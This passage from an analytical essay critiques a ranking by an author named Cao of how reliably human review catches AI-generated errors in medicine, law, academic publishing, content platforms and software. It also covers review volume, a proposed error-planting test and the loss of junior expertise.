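The ranking has its weakest support at the top, where it places medicine. Cao's evidence is that clinicians still oversee AI-drafted discharge summaries and emergency notes. This shows that the drafts are nominally checked, but the doctors who missed two-thirds of the faulty messages were overseeing drafts too. Even if medicine has the smallest unchecked share, it can still have a very large number of unchecked notes, as the estimate shows. The stages compare the benefit of one inspection with its cost and leave out volume.

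Sanctions give lawyers a reason to confirm that cited cases exist, so the second stage fits court filings fairly well. But the usage surveys suggest that filings are only part of lawyers' AI work. Law360's respondents used AI mostly for research, correspondence, and creating and summarising documents, much of which never reaches a judge. Legal advice that no opponent reads probably belongs nearer the bottom of the ranking.

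Academic publishing fits the third stage well. Peer review took an estimated 100 million hours or more in 2020, before AI writing tools were common. Cao cites a study which found that redundant papers based on the NHANES health survey increased seventeenfold between 2022 and 2024. Invented references are an exception, because a program can now look for them cheaply. Cao also places the cURL project's security reports in this stage, although by 2026 accurate reports were straining its maintainers too.

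Content platforms are the clearest case, although knowing whether a video used AI is different from knowing whether it contains errors. Labels showing which videos used AI could help people who make careful work by hand while still leaving viewers unable to tell which claims are true.

Cao doesn't assign finance a stage and covers software only through cURL. Software would be hard to place because the large organisations review most changes, while most of the agents' pull requests on GitHub get no review. Such differences within one domain may be as large as those between Cao's stages.

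Cao accepts that evidence of experts "routinely and economically distinguishing sources at production scale" would count against the ranking. A better test for errors would measure the same thing in every field, for example by planting similar mistakes in notes, briefs, papers and code and counting how many the usual review misses. If doctors missed as many as journal reviewers do, medicine would not belong in a stage of its own.

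Like Catalini and colleagues, Cao warns that a loss of junior jobs could leave fewer experts to check AI work. New-graduate hiring at the largest technology companies fell by 25% from 2023 to 2024, though AI was not the only reason. In the American Medical Association survey, 70% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, while 28% were that concerned about their own skills. If they are right, future doctors could read every note as closely as doctors do now and still catch fewer errors.
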